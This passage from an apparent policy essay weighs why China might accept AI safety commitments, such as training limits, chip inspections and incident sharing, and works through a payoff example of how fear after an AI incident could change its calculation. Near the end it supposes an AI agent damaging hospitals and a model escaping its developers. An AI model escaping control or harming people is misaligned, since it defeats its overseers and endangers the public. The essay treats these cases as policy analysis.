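Other commitments would hurt somebody powerful in China, and only a government with a strong motive would make them. For example, China could stop a leading company from releasing a competitive model because the model failed a test for loss of control. It could also let foreign inspectors count the chips in a large data centre, or tell the US government about a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory before outsiders noticed it.

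The circumstances would then help to identify China's motive. Admitting inspectors soon after the United States approved sales of better chips to it would favour the broad version of the domestic-gains explanation. Threat recognition would be the better explanation if China was offered nothing in return, faced no threat to its exports and acted after its own scientists reported something alarming. If China made a public concession after most other countries had signed, that would point to concern for its reputation, as in the nuclear test ban.

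### Could fear be enough?

People who hope China will act because it recognizes the threat can reply that the older cases are a poor guide to AI, because no Chinese leader ever expected ozone loss or methane to bring down the state. A serious AI incident, or much stronger evidence that people are about to lose control of AI, could persuade leaders to accept heavy burdens even if reducing the threat were the only gain. SARS had a similar effect on disease surveillance within a few months.

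Suppose an incident triples every estimate of harm in the invented example of a training limit. If the United States continues regardless, China now avoids harm worth 6 by stopping, still far less than the 30 it would give up, so it would keep training despite the greater fear. If the United States stops only when China does, the harm avoided rises from 20 to 60, and China comes out ahead by 50. China would lose 24 if the United States cheated, so it should accept the limit as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 50 ÷ 74, or about 68 percent, compared with 26 percent before the incident.

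Fear could therefore be enough for China to agree without gaining chips or market access, but for this measure the United States would also have to be willing to stop. Fear alone could be enough for China to limit releases of model weights, since China controls most of that danger itself.

The reply depends on leaders drawing the right lesson from an incident. They might instead conclude that they need stronger models to defend themselves, as China's security ministry could in response to Mythos. In the United States, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the essay proposing a slowdown that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". Fear of the technology and fear of the rival can grow together, so in the example stopping would have both greater benefits and greater drawbacks.

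China's response to an AI incident would depend largely on the kind of incident. If an American agent damaged Chinese hospitals, many in Beijing would see it as an attack or American negligence, and might ask for more computing power. If a Chinese model escaped its developers in Shenzhen, leaders could not blame a foreigner so easily, but the company and the city would have strong reasons to hide it. An incident would be most likely to move both governments if each could examine it independently and neither could blame the other. Without a working channel for sharing information about incidents, they might not learn enough in time to agree on what had happened.
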